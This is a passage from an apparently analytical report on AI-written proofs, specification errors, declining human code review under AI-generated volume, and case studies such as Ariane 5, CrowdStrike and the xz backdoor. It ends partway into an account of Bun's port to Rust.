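The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, with all their code in one file. They do not cover a web browser that uses one of these libraries in several threads at once, just as the proof about the bank did not cover two simultaneous transfers. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of Linux rather than Linux itself. Anthropic warns that verified software can still have bugs. The results come from companies that hope others will use their methods, although a checked proof depends less on its author's honesty than most corporate claims do.

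### What "does not crash" leaves unsaid

Suppose a shop's software takes a price and a percentage discount and returns the amount to charge. For a price of 80 and a discount of 25%, it should return 60. A careless version does the same calculation for any discount, so a customer who enters 150% gets a charge of 80 − 120 = −40, and the shop pays her. A useless version always returns 0. A good version refuses discounts below 0% or above 100%. Three plausible specifications treat these versions differently:

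| Specification | Good version | Careless version | Useless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never crashes | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| It never returns a negative amount | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
| For discounts from 0% to 100%, it returns the discounted price | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |

The first specification could be proved for all three programs. The second and third together exclude the careless and useless versions, but they would still allow a program that gives the goods away whenever someone enters 150%. The shop has to decide what should happen in that case, and it can't derive the answer from a property shared by all programs.

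The blockchain developer Category Labs proved a property of this more specific kind. Its system accepts transactions before executing them, so an account might spend its money in between and be unable to pay the fee. The company proved that for any transaction the system accepts, the account will be able to pay at least the fee when the transaction is executed. An exception to the rule lets an account draw on a reserve, but only if it has no delegation in force and no recent request to add or remove one. A fuzzer looking for crashes would not test for any of this.

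Category Labs wrote the proof by hand in July 2025 because AI agents were still poor at Rocq. The proof was about a model of the system and took four person-weeks. The company now thinks agents could do more than 95% of such a proof. They would still need someone to explain why unpaid fees are a problem and which accounts deserve the exception.

### Wrong specifications in a benchmark

Even experts who write short specifications carefully often get them wrong. CLEVER, a benchmark published in 2025, has 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the description and prove that it is equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original trial, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems.

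*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026; first released in May as *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*) reports a new attempt at CLEVER using agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents completed up to 59 problems under the benchmark's rules. In many of the other cases, they reported that the reference itself was wrong. The paper concludes that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

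The references tended to be too weak. Some, for example, did not restrict what a program does with inputs outside the valid range, the same gap that lets the careless discount program meet the third specification. An earlier automated check with generated test cases had flagged only 18 problems as defective.

In 13 further cases, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning. For example, someone who asks for a program that counts words may not have considered whether "well-known" is one word or two. The researchers asked Claude to write out every reading the descriptions allowed for the 105 problems it had not yet matched in that round. Only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications were provably equivalent to the reference. Claude could list the possible meanings but could not determine which one the author had chosen.

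When the researchers excluded the faulty parts of the benchmark, the agents solved between 75% and 96% of the problems from start to finish, depending on the model. This figure is less certain than the count of faulty references, because the agents judged whether their own specifications were reasonable, and the researchers systematically inspected only the best agent's. CLEVER's programs are also tiny compared with the systems in VeruSAGE. The trial complements VeruSAGE because it starts from ordinary English, so it includes the step that VeruSAGE's experts had already done.

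These results are encouraging for using AI to help check specifications. In the experiments by Siu and colleagues, people missed most of the specifications that permitted a bad outcome, while here agents found 80 faults that the benchmark's authors had overlooked. But the agents could compare each specification with an English description, and the benchmark's authors could still say what they had meant. Without either, an agent could only report that a specification looks odd.

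### Knowing which rule to check

An AI reviewer can examine code without writing a formal proof, which takes much less work, but it can miss faults that a proof would expose. Category Labs reports that a proof about its code revealed undefined behaviour that a review by Claude had missed. Undefined behaviour is an operation to which the programming language gives no meaning, so the compiler may turn it into anything. A proof can expose such faults because it cannot be finished until every line that matters has been dealt with, including lines that look harmless to a reviewer. The company's proof about fees could not have found this fault, because its model of accounts and balances leaves out how the code uses memory.

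One company's example cannot show how often this happens. It is also a favourable case for proof, because undefined behaviour is a fault in any program and so nobody had to invent the rule. Most of the rules that matter to a business apply only to its own software.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an Anthropic experiment on 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. In a logic bug, a program breaks a rule it should follow, called an invariant, which often nobody has written down. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code and asked it to find inputs that would trigger the bug. In half of the trials, they also told it which invariant the code violated, to test how much this helped.

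The trial compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and investigates possible faults. In informal correctness proofs, it writes an argument in ordinary language that the code is correct, and no proof checker confirms the argument. The third method combines the model with fuzzing, and the fourth combines it with symbolic execution, which replaces particular inputs with symbols and calculates which inputs would reach each part of the program.

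| Method | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by AI | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

When the model had the rule, its informal proofs found all the bugs, including 13 it had missed without the rule, a result too one-sided to be luck. The model could evidently reason about these programs well enough to find the faults, and most of its failures came from lacking the rule. Anthropic's researchers also say that forming the hypothesis from source code alone remains a challenge.

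The informed trials gave the model more help than a real team could. The researchers supplied the one rule they knew the code broke, which also suggested where to look. A team that writes down 200 rules in advance does not know which one its next change will violate. The right-hand column therefore shows the most a correct rule can contribute.

Code review and informal proofs differed by three bugs, and a sample of 21 bugs is too small to show whether code review is better. Seventeen of the bugs came from two projects, a database and an image library, so the percentages may not apply to other software. The experiment had no human reviewers for comparison. The researchers counted an input as a success if the program behaved differently before and after the repair, and they assumed that the model had reasoned correctly about the rule.

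Memory may also have raised the scores. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed later. The strongest model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the 21 bugs from source code alone, including five of the nine that no model recalled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 and none of those nine, so the improvement between models is probably real.

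Models are therefore getting better at working out the rules themselves. Outside the benchmark, informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can run safely in the kernel. They also showed that the Rust compiler could accept code that used memory the program had already released, which Rust's checks should prevent. People rely on both tools when they decide not to read code, so repairing them strengthens the second test of control for many other programs.

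A model can infer a rule only if the code, its documentation or similar programs contain some trace of it. If a shop owner never wants to give more than 50% off but has never told anyone, the discount program contains no evidence of that rule. An AI reviewer might approve a 90% discount, and so might a human reviewer who had never met the owner.

### Long proofs of short statements

AI systems have also written mathematical proofs that nobody can read in full. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Claude's agents translated it into Lean in 11 days with only occasional human guidance, proving about 30,300 intermediate theorems. Anthropic had expected the task to take years.

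That project formalised an argument mathematicians already accepted. The Riemann Hypothesis was still unproved when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had found a proof. He released 17 million lines of Lean code. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that he publicly said he was presenting the argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics.

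The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several checkers on a plain-data export of the proof to guard against malicious code. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is a sensible response to the bugs that people and AI models found in Lean's kernel a few months earlier. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that someone rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got the same file of more than 61 billion bytes.

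People can rely on these proofs without reading them because the statements are short and public. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The Riemann Hypothesis states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. Each statement fits on one line once its terms are defined, and Mathlib's users had examined the definitions for their own purposes.

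Fermat and Riemann also wrote their statements long before the proofs, in 1637 and 1859, so no AI system could have weakened them to make a proof succeed. A famous conjecture therefore has the independence that De Millo and colleagues wanted from a specification. In Fermat's case, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem it had proved matched Mathlib's version.

Most software has no such statement. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first define how an application should behave, and that its designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. Software that implements a published standard is more like mathematics in this respect. In the work with Theorem, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the public description of a compressed data format. Compilers and cryptographic libraries have similar advantages,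 although the faults in Cryspen's specifications show that people can still copy a standard incorrectly.

A program designed around a formal theorem may still need a person to compare different descriptions of it. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve to give users a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers do not promise that their paper, Lean description and running code all agree. The developers provide a visual guide to the Lean statements so that people can review them by hand.

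Having either kind of proof does not mean that people understand why it works. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human yet understands it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he did not understand it either, adding, "But I have to do the work." Mathematicians have a strong reason to study the proof because they want to know why the hypothesis is true. A company with a verified image decoder has little reason to study its proof until it wants to change the decoder in a way that the agent cannot prove safe, and then it may have to do so in a hurry.

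### Who writes the specification

In *Prediction*, published in December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Cheaper proofs would let people verify far more software, he wrote, and AI-written code would give them more reason to. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. If the system produces an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the system tries again. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, also expects verification to spread.

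In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) gives similar reasons for the revival. He argues that coding agents leave people with an incomplete understanding of the programs the agents write, and that they also make verification easier to add to ordinary development. He expects that once writing code is very fast, the remaining gains will come from assuring its correctness.

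Much of Kleppmann's prediction has come true. He described the checker too confidently, given the kernel bugs that AI models later helped to find, but the verified checkers used on the Riemann proof come closer to his description. His argument is weaker where it presents proof and human review as alternatives, since a reviewer may catch a wrong specification.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that verification has become mainstream and is optimistic about it. But hearing that a system is formally verified does not make him confident that it is correct, because people use the phrase for many different achievements. In his view, engineers have moved from asking how to prove something to asking what they can prove. The proofs for the 239 entry points showed that they do not crash, but a customer who heard only "verified" could easily assume more.

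Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is in specifications, models and assumptions. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had reported that he asked Claude to formalise a software library and, after only a couple of short prompts, received 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but argue that such a run does not show that the code is correct. Their company sells help with specifications, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the errors in CLEVER support their argument.

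The two sides disagree less than they appear to. When proofs take little effort to produce, their use can spread quickly wherever everyone already agrees on the rule a program must follow, as with memory safety, undefined behaviour and published data formats. Proofs also become easier for a program that serves one organisation, but somebody there still has to know what the organisation wants and recognise when a formal statement does not express it.

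Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes how the company chose what to prove about Binder, a Linux driver recently rewritten in Rust. Before proving anything, it consulted the driver's maintainer, who named two properties worth proving. No request from an ordinary program should make the code panic (stop with an error that could crash the system), and the driver's cleanup must exactly match the objects it has translated. The head of the Rust for Linux project also asked whether the proof would cover the whole chain and whether the team could maintain the proof as the code changed.

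The first property is close to what Claude proved for the 239 entry points. The second came from someone who knew what the driver does with those objects and what could go wrong if it lost track of them. People usually learn this by maintaining the code, so a maintainer who leaves most of that work to agents may be unable to answer the same question in ten years.

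## Studies of analysis tools and code review in working organisations

Researchers can use companies' software maintenance records to see which warnings developers acted on, who reviewed each change and how long the review took. The records cover years of ordinary work on large systems, which the short experiments could not. But companies rarely assign tools at random, which makes a tool's effect hard to isolate, and researchers cannot tell from a log of approvals what the reviewers understood.

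### Warnings during review and in a batch

Facebook's experience suggests that the timing of a warning can matter more than its accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first used its static analyser, Infer, on its Android code. Infer ran on all of the code every night, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 warnings to the engineers who seemed best placed to fix them. The engineers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than a fifth were false alarms. The team then ran Infer on each change when its author submitted it for review, and posted the warnings as comments. Engineers fixed more than 70% of these, although the analysis and the rate of false alarms were the same as before.

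Distefano and colleagues give two explanations. An engineer who receives a warning about old code has to put current work aside and recall how that code works, while the author of a change under review still has it in mind. It is also obvious who should deal with a warning about a new change, whereas someone has to guess who should deal with one about old code. Selection may also have contributed, because old code has already been used and people are less likely to notice the faults that remain in it.

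Google had similarly disappointing results with an analysis tool called FindBugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that hundreds of engineers spent a week in 2009 reviewing 3,954 of the tool's warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Google later asked developers about faults its tools had flagged. The developers considered 74% of those flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase.

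Google's toolmakers counted a warning as an "effective" false alarm if the developer took no useful action, even if the warning was correct. An analysis could appear in code review only if fewer than 10% of its warnings were false alarms in this sense, and reviewers could click a button to report unhelpful warnings. Facebook accepted more false alarms from its security analyser, because a missed security fault can do much more harm.

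These rules kept developers reading the warnings, but made it harder to find out whether software does what people decided, which is the second test of control. A check that finds serious faults would fail Google's rule if developers ignored a fifth of its warnings. If such tools make no comments on a change, that is therefore weak evidence that the change is safe. Coding agents might make batches of old warnings useful again, since an agent can work through hundreds without losing its place in other work, but people would still have to review the repairs.

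### One company's order to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a change that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

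The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The size of this effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and stricter statistical methods gave smaller estimates. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

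The number of people who reviewed code grew much more slowly than the number of changes. Pull requests increased 3.1 times and reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded mostly by handing review to AI tools:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
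| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The amount of code without human review grew more than the percentages suggest, because there were about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. Of those 100, 11 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the later 310, nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

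The delays also suggest that reviewers had reached their limit. Among merged pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth had taken more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold later peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company-wide average did not show this increase because a growing share of changes skipped this kind of review.

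Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with a change because AI had written it. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. He et al. compared labelled pull requests with unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. The labelled changes may have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the comparison is some evidence against the idea that people stop paying attention as soon as an agent writes the code; attention fell mainly because there was too much code.

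### Whether a flat revert rate means that control was kept

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly during the study. The merge rate, the share of pull requests accepted, fell gradually from 91% to 85%. On these measures, tripling the volume and automating most of the review did no visible harm.

The revert rate has the same weakness as Google's count of reversed changes, because it includes only the harm that people notice. The figures below are invented, but they show how a flat rate could hide a serious decline:

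| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Harmful changes | 20 (2%) | 124 (4%) |
| Noticed and reverted | 10 (half) | 31 (a quarter) |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful changes still in use | 10 | 93 |

Reviewers who comment on a smaller share of changes will probably notice fewer of the harmful ones, so the second column is plausible. The real figures could also be much better, and the revert rate would not show that either.

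Much of the AI-authored code had also been in use for less than six months when the study ended, because the share of AI-authored pull requests rose fastest after November 2025. Some problems might not have appeared yet, such as a fault in a calculation that runs once a year or the difficulty of changing a program that nobody on the team understands.

He and colleagues looked for subtler signs of trouble. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within a week. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been more active in general rather than repairing damage. The test would miss repairs made by a colleague or after the first week. The number of bug fixes per developer also grew about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without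 the company's bug reports, the researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code.

The company did not have the sudden, obvious collapse in quality that some critics of AI-written code would have predicted. But its flat revert rate is not evidence that people kept control of the software.

### Comments per line in open-source AI projects

A single company might be unusual, and this one had put no limit on its spending on AI tools. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for the same decline in public code on GitHub. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, when their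 methods detected no AI use in any pull request.

They measured how many pull requests had a formal review by someone other than the author, and how many comments human reviewers attached to particular lines. They calculated the comment rate by dividing the number of comments by the number of lines changed in the pull requests that people had reviewed. They counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, so that a few long arguments would not distort the result. They also separated out 42 "fleet" accounts, which used automation to get at least 300 pull requests merged in a quarter.

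People reviewed about 80% of pull requests from ordinary accounts without detected AI use, and that share hardly changed over time. It was typically about eight percentage points lower where there was evidence of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers gave every contributor equal weight, which suggests that a small number of prolific people caused it. For fleet accounts, the share reviewed by people fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by the end of the study period, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

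Comments per line fell much further, to 36% of their early-2024 level by June 2026 for pull requests with detected AI use and 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code.

Part of this fall could reflect longer pull requests rather than a change in reviewers' habits. If reviewers always left two comments per pull request, an increase in its typical length from 35 lines to 61, as at the company that doubled its output, would reduce comments per line to 57% of their old level. That would account for a large part of the fall, though not all of it. The fall would still not be harmless, because a longer change usually contains more that could be wrong.

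Other explanations are harder to measure. Automated reviewers now catch many small mistakes, which leaves people less to comment on. The researchers found traces of AI use in only 17% of pull requests and call that a minimum, so the group without detected AI use certainly contains some AI-written code. The comparison period is a single quarter, followed by a gap of more than a year, so the data cannot show whether comments were already becoming rarer before agents arrived. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a change in such measures does not prove that people understand less, and want independent auditors to question developers directly.

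Both studies found that human comments fell sharply relative to the amount of code. They differ on whether people still formally review changes, perhaps because open-source projects often accept code from strangers and so have more reason to keep a human check. Comments are a more sensitive warning sign than review rates, since the share of changes with a human approval showed nothing unusual in most of these projects.

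### How experienced developers say they stay in charge

Some developers supervise agents closely. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people accept an agent's code without studying it.

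The developers decided what the software should do mainly by planning. Of the 13, 11 were building or designing something new, and all 11 either wrote the plan or revised the agent's draft. They then typically gave the agent only about two steps per request. Two had plans of 70 steps or more but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The developers checked the results by reading the changes, running tests and trying the program themselves.

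How the developers checked the agent's work depended on what they knew. The nine who let an agent write code in their own field reviewed every change. The three working outside their field did not always read the code. They watched what the agent decided to do and how the program behaved, and two stopped the agent from installing third-party software. The last developer wrote his own code and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar program. So developers relied more on the program's visible behaviour when they were less able to judge its code. That can work for a web page, where a mistake often shows on the screen, but it is much less safe for a payment system or a backup.

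This study is better evidence of what careful developers can do than of what most developers do every day. People probably review more carefully when researchers are watching. The survey went to GitHub users with an interest in AI projects, and only 6% replied. The sessions took place between August and October 2025, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a later revision of the paper that better agents may since have reduced the need to read every line.

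More recent accounts describe developers reading less code and spending more time watching agents work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason for intervening (65%) was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction. About half had intervened because it changed more than they had asked for. Developers also wanted the agent to stop by itself at certain points, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

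Well-known programmers disagree about how much code to read. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares the published advice of several of them. Armin Ronacher uses an agent to review code but writes, "I still review every line". Peter Steinberger reads little code, but watches the agent work and interrupts it when necessary. Some people at AI companies have gone further. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

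Bainbridge's warning about attention applies to developers who watch agents in this way. Requiring an agent to stop before certain actions partly solves this problem, as long as those actions include the ones that turn out to matter.

### Review backlogs and lost understanding

Developers who build coding agents were among the first to use them heavily, so their experience may show what other teams will face. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of these developers at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others. They found that as writing code took less effort, more of the work went into stating requirements, reviewing generated code and evaluating how agents behaved.

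An interviewee in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) reported that one developer's weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another described a backlog of pull requests because agents produced them faster than people could review them. Reading 20,000 lines at one line every five seconds, without pausing to think, would take almost 28 hours.

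Lyu and colleagues say that "comprehension debt" builds up when agents add code faster than developers can understand it. Some teams propose to stop trying to understand all the code. They would keep the specifications, tests and supporting infrastructure, and have an agent rebuild the program from these when necessary. This applies Kohl and Carro's idea that people can keep control through intent and verification, and it has the same weakness. The interviewees also reported that a team may start to treat a test as the definition of correct behaviour merely because the test exists. If nobody remembers what the test was supposed to protect, a program rebuilt to pass it could be wrong in the same way as the old one.

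Companies can also lose control of the agent itself. The interviewees described updates by AI providers that changed how an agent planned and used its tools, even when the team had not changed its own code or instructions. A developer who had learned over several months where the agent usually went wrong would then have to relearn it.

Most survey respondents agreed with the study's main findings, but they were rating statements the researchers had already written, which makes agreement easy. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. The study shows that these problems exist in several organisations, but it does not show how common they are.

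### What the records cannot settle

None of these studies can show whether reviewers understood what they approved. A reviewer might approve a change without comment after an hour of careful reading or without reading it at all. A comment is better evidence that someone read part of the change, but people can comment on a variable's name without knowing what the program does. The earlier GitHub data in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) have the same limitation. Developers rejected most agents' pull requests faster than people's, but the records could not show whether they had examined the requests or merely sorted them.

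The records are also becoming less complete. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) points out that developers increasingly review a change in conversation with an agent, which leaves no trace in the pull request. Zed, a company that makes a code editor, has turned off pull requests for one of its projects. A researcher who counted pull request comments there would find none, however carefully the developers had worked.

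The same paper cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. Faros compared the periods of lowest and highest AI use in organisations with 22,000 developers in total. In the periods of highest use, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests were merged without review. These changes are in the same direction as those at the company that doubled its output, but Faros has a commercial interest in the subject, and much else may have changed between the two periods.

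A company could learn more by testing its reviewers than by counting their comments. It could add harmless faults to a few proposed changes and see how many the reviewers catch. Or it could quiz reviewers on the changes they approved, much as Balepur and colleagues suggest quizzing programmers on their own code. Either test would show whether an automated reviewer makes people more or less careful, which none of these records can show.

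### Working conditions that made a difference

Analysis tools at Facebook and Google changed developers' behaviour when warnings reached the author of a change before it was merged and most of the warnings were worth acting on. If an agent writes the code and the person responsible never reads the warnings, meeting both conditions is not enough to keep that person in control. The agent may improve the program by resolving a warning itself, but nobody learns anything about the program from the fix.

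Human review led to changes in the code when reviewers had time for it and knew the field. The company that doubled its output had set a target for merged changes but none for review, so its main measure of success improved while written human review became rarer. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer look at. A rule for skipping review would at least let the company reserve its reviewers' limited time for the payment code and have an automated tool approve a new button colour.

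The pace also has to suit the people who supervise. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a case study of one long project, argues that a team can sustain the speed of agents only if it has built checks and limits for them to work within, and that better controls allow a faster pace. The project had such controls, but the paper still reports physical strain from long sessions and neglected personal relationships. It warns that agents let people keep up extreme working patterns for longer than is healthy.

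## Case reports of control kept and lost

Company records cover thousands of changes but rarely show what anyone knew when approving one. Investigators of a single case can ask what the checks detected, what the people responsible knew, and whether they could have stopped or changed the software in time. There are detailed accounts of three well-known failures and of two recent projects in which AI agents wrote nearly all the code.

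### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that engineers had reused, almost unchanged, from Ariane 4.

The Ariane 5 software ran in two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. It calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit number, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value did not fit and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit failed for the same reason a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic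 data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung as far as they could go.

By then the calculation served no purpose, and it was due to stop about ten seconds after the failure it caused. It helped to align the units before lift-off, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

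The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification.

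The supplier also never tested the inertial reference units with Ariane 5's trajectory, though it did test them under harsher conditions than it expected in flight. Simulations of the whole flight used software stand-ins for the units, because the project had decided in 1992 to leave out the real ones. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault.

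Formal verification would not have been enough. The supplier had followed the specification, so proving that the units met the specification would have confirmed that they shut down when it required. An interval analysis using Ariane 4's range of speeds would have found the conversion safe. The analysis would have given a warning with Ariane 5's range, but someone would first have had to realise that the range had changed.

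Nobody could have intervened during the flight, because the rocket began to disintegrate about two seconds after the units failed. People could have kept control only through the design, for example by having the units continue with their best estimates after an error. The Board blamed the shutdown rule on a habit of planning for random hardware failures. A second unit protects well against those failures, but not against a software fault that both units share.

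### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs partly inside the Windows kernel and receives frequent updates describing new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but some were at hospitals and airlines.

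CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a miscount. The definition for one type of update listed 21 fields to compare with activity on the machine, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. A program called the Content Validator checked every update against the definition, so it accepted an update that used the 21st field. Falcon then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list, and crashed the machine.

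Until that day, the 21st field had always contained a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, so Falcon had never needed to read a value for it. The automated tests used a wildcard there, and so did the four updates of this type that the company had released in March and April. These tests and updates could not have revealed the fault, although their success looked like evidence that the next update would be safe.

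CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the update: the tests in March, the earlier successful releases, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The people responsible therefore knew that the update had passed the validator. But the validator could check only whether the update matched its definition, and nobody had tried it in Falcon itself before releasing it.

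Customers had more control over new versions of Falcon's program. CrowdStrike released those in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to the July update, because CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data rather than code. The distinction made little difference to customers such as hospitals, because a data file can crash a kernel program just as a code change can.

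CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that connected later, but it came too late for many others, which were already restarting over and over. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online.

CrowdStrike has since added a check that the two counts agree and another that prevents Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also now tests every field with a non-wildcard value and releases these updates in stages. Staged release is probably the most valuable change because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought to test for.

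### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered an odd warning from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced the problem to xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems. On 29 March, he reported on a public mailing list that the library's two latest versions contained a backdoor.

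Someone using the name Jia Tan planted the backdoor in xz after about two years of useful contributions, during which the project made this person a maintainer. Anyone could read xz's public source code, but the packages that Linux distributors downloaded differed from it, so reviewers who read only the public source did not see all the code that would run. Following Thompson's advice and trusting the programmers instead would not have helped, because the attacker had already earned that trust.

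Distributors could go back to an older version, and most had not yet put the affected versions into their stable releases. People kept control of nearly all the machines at risk, but only because one engineer was curious about a short login delay. If the backdoor had slowed logins less, it might have reached many more machines before anyone noticed it.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Forgetting to release memory, or releasing it twice, caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many such mistakes.

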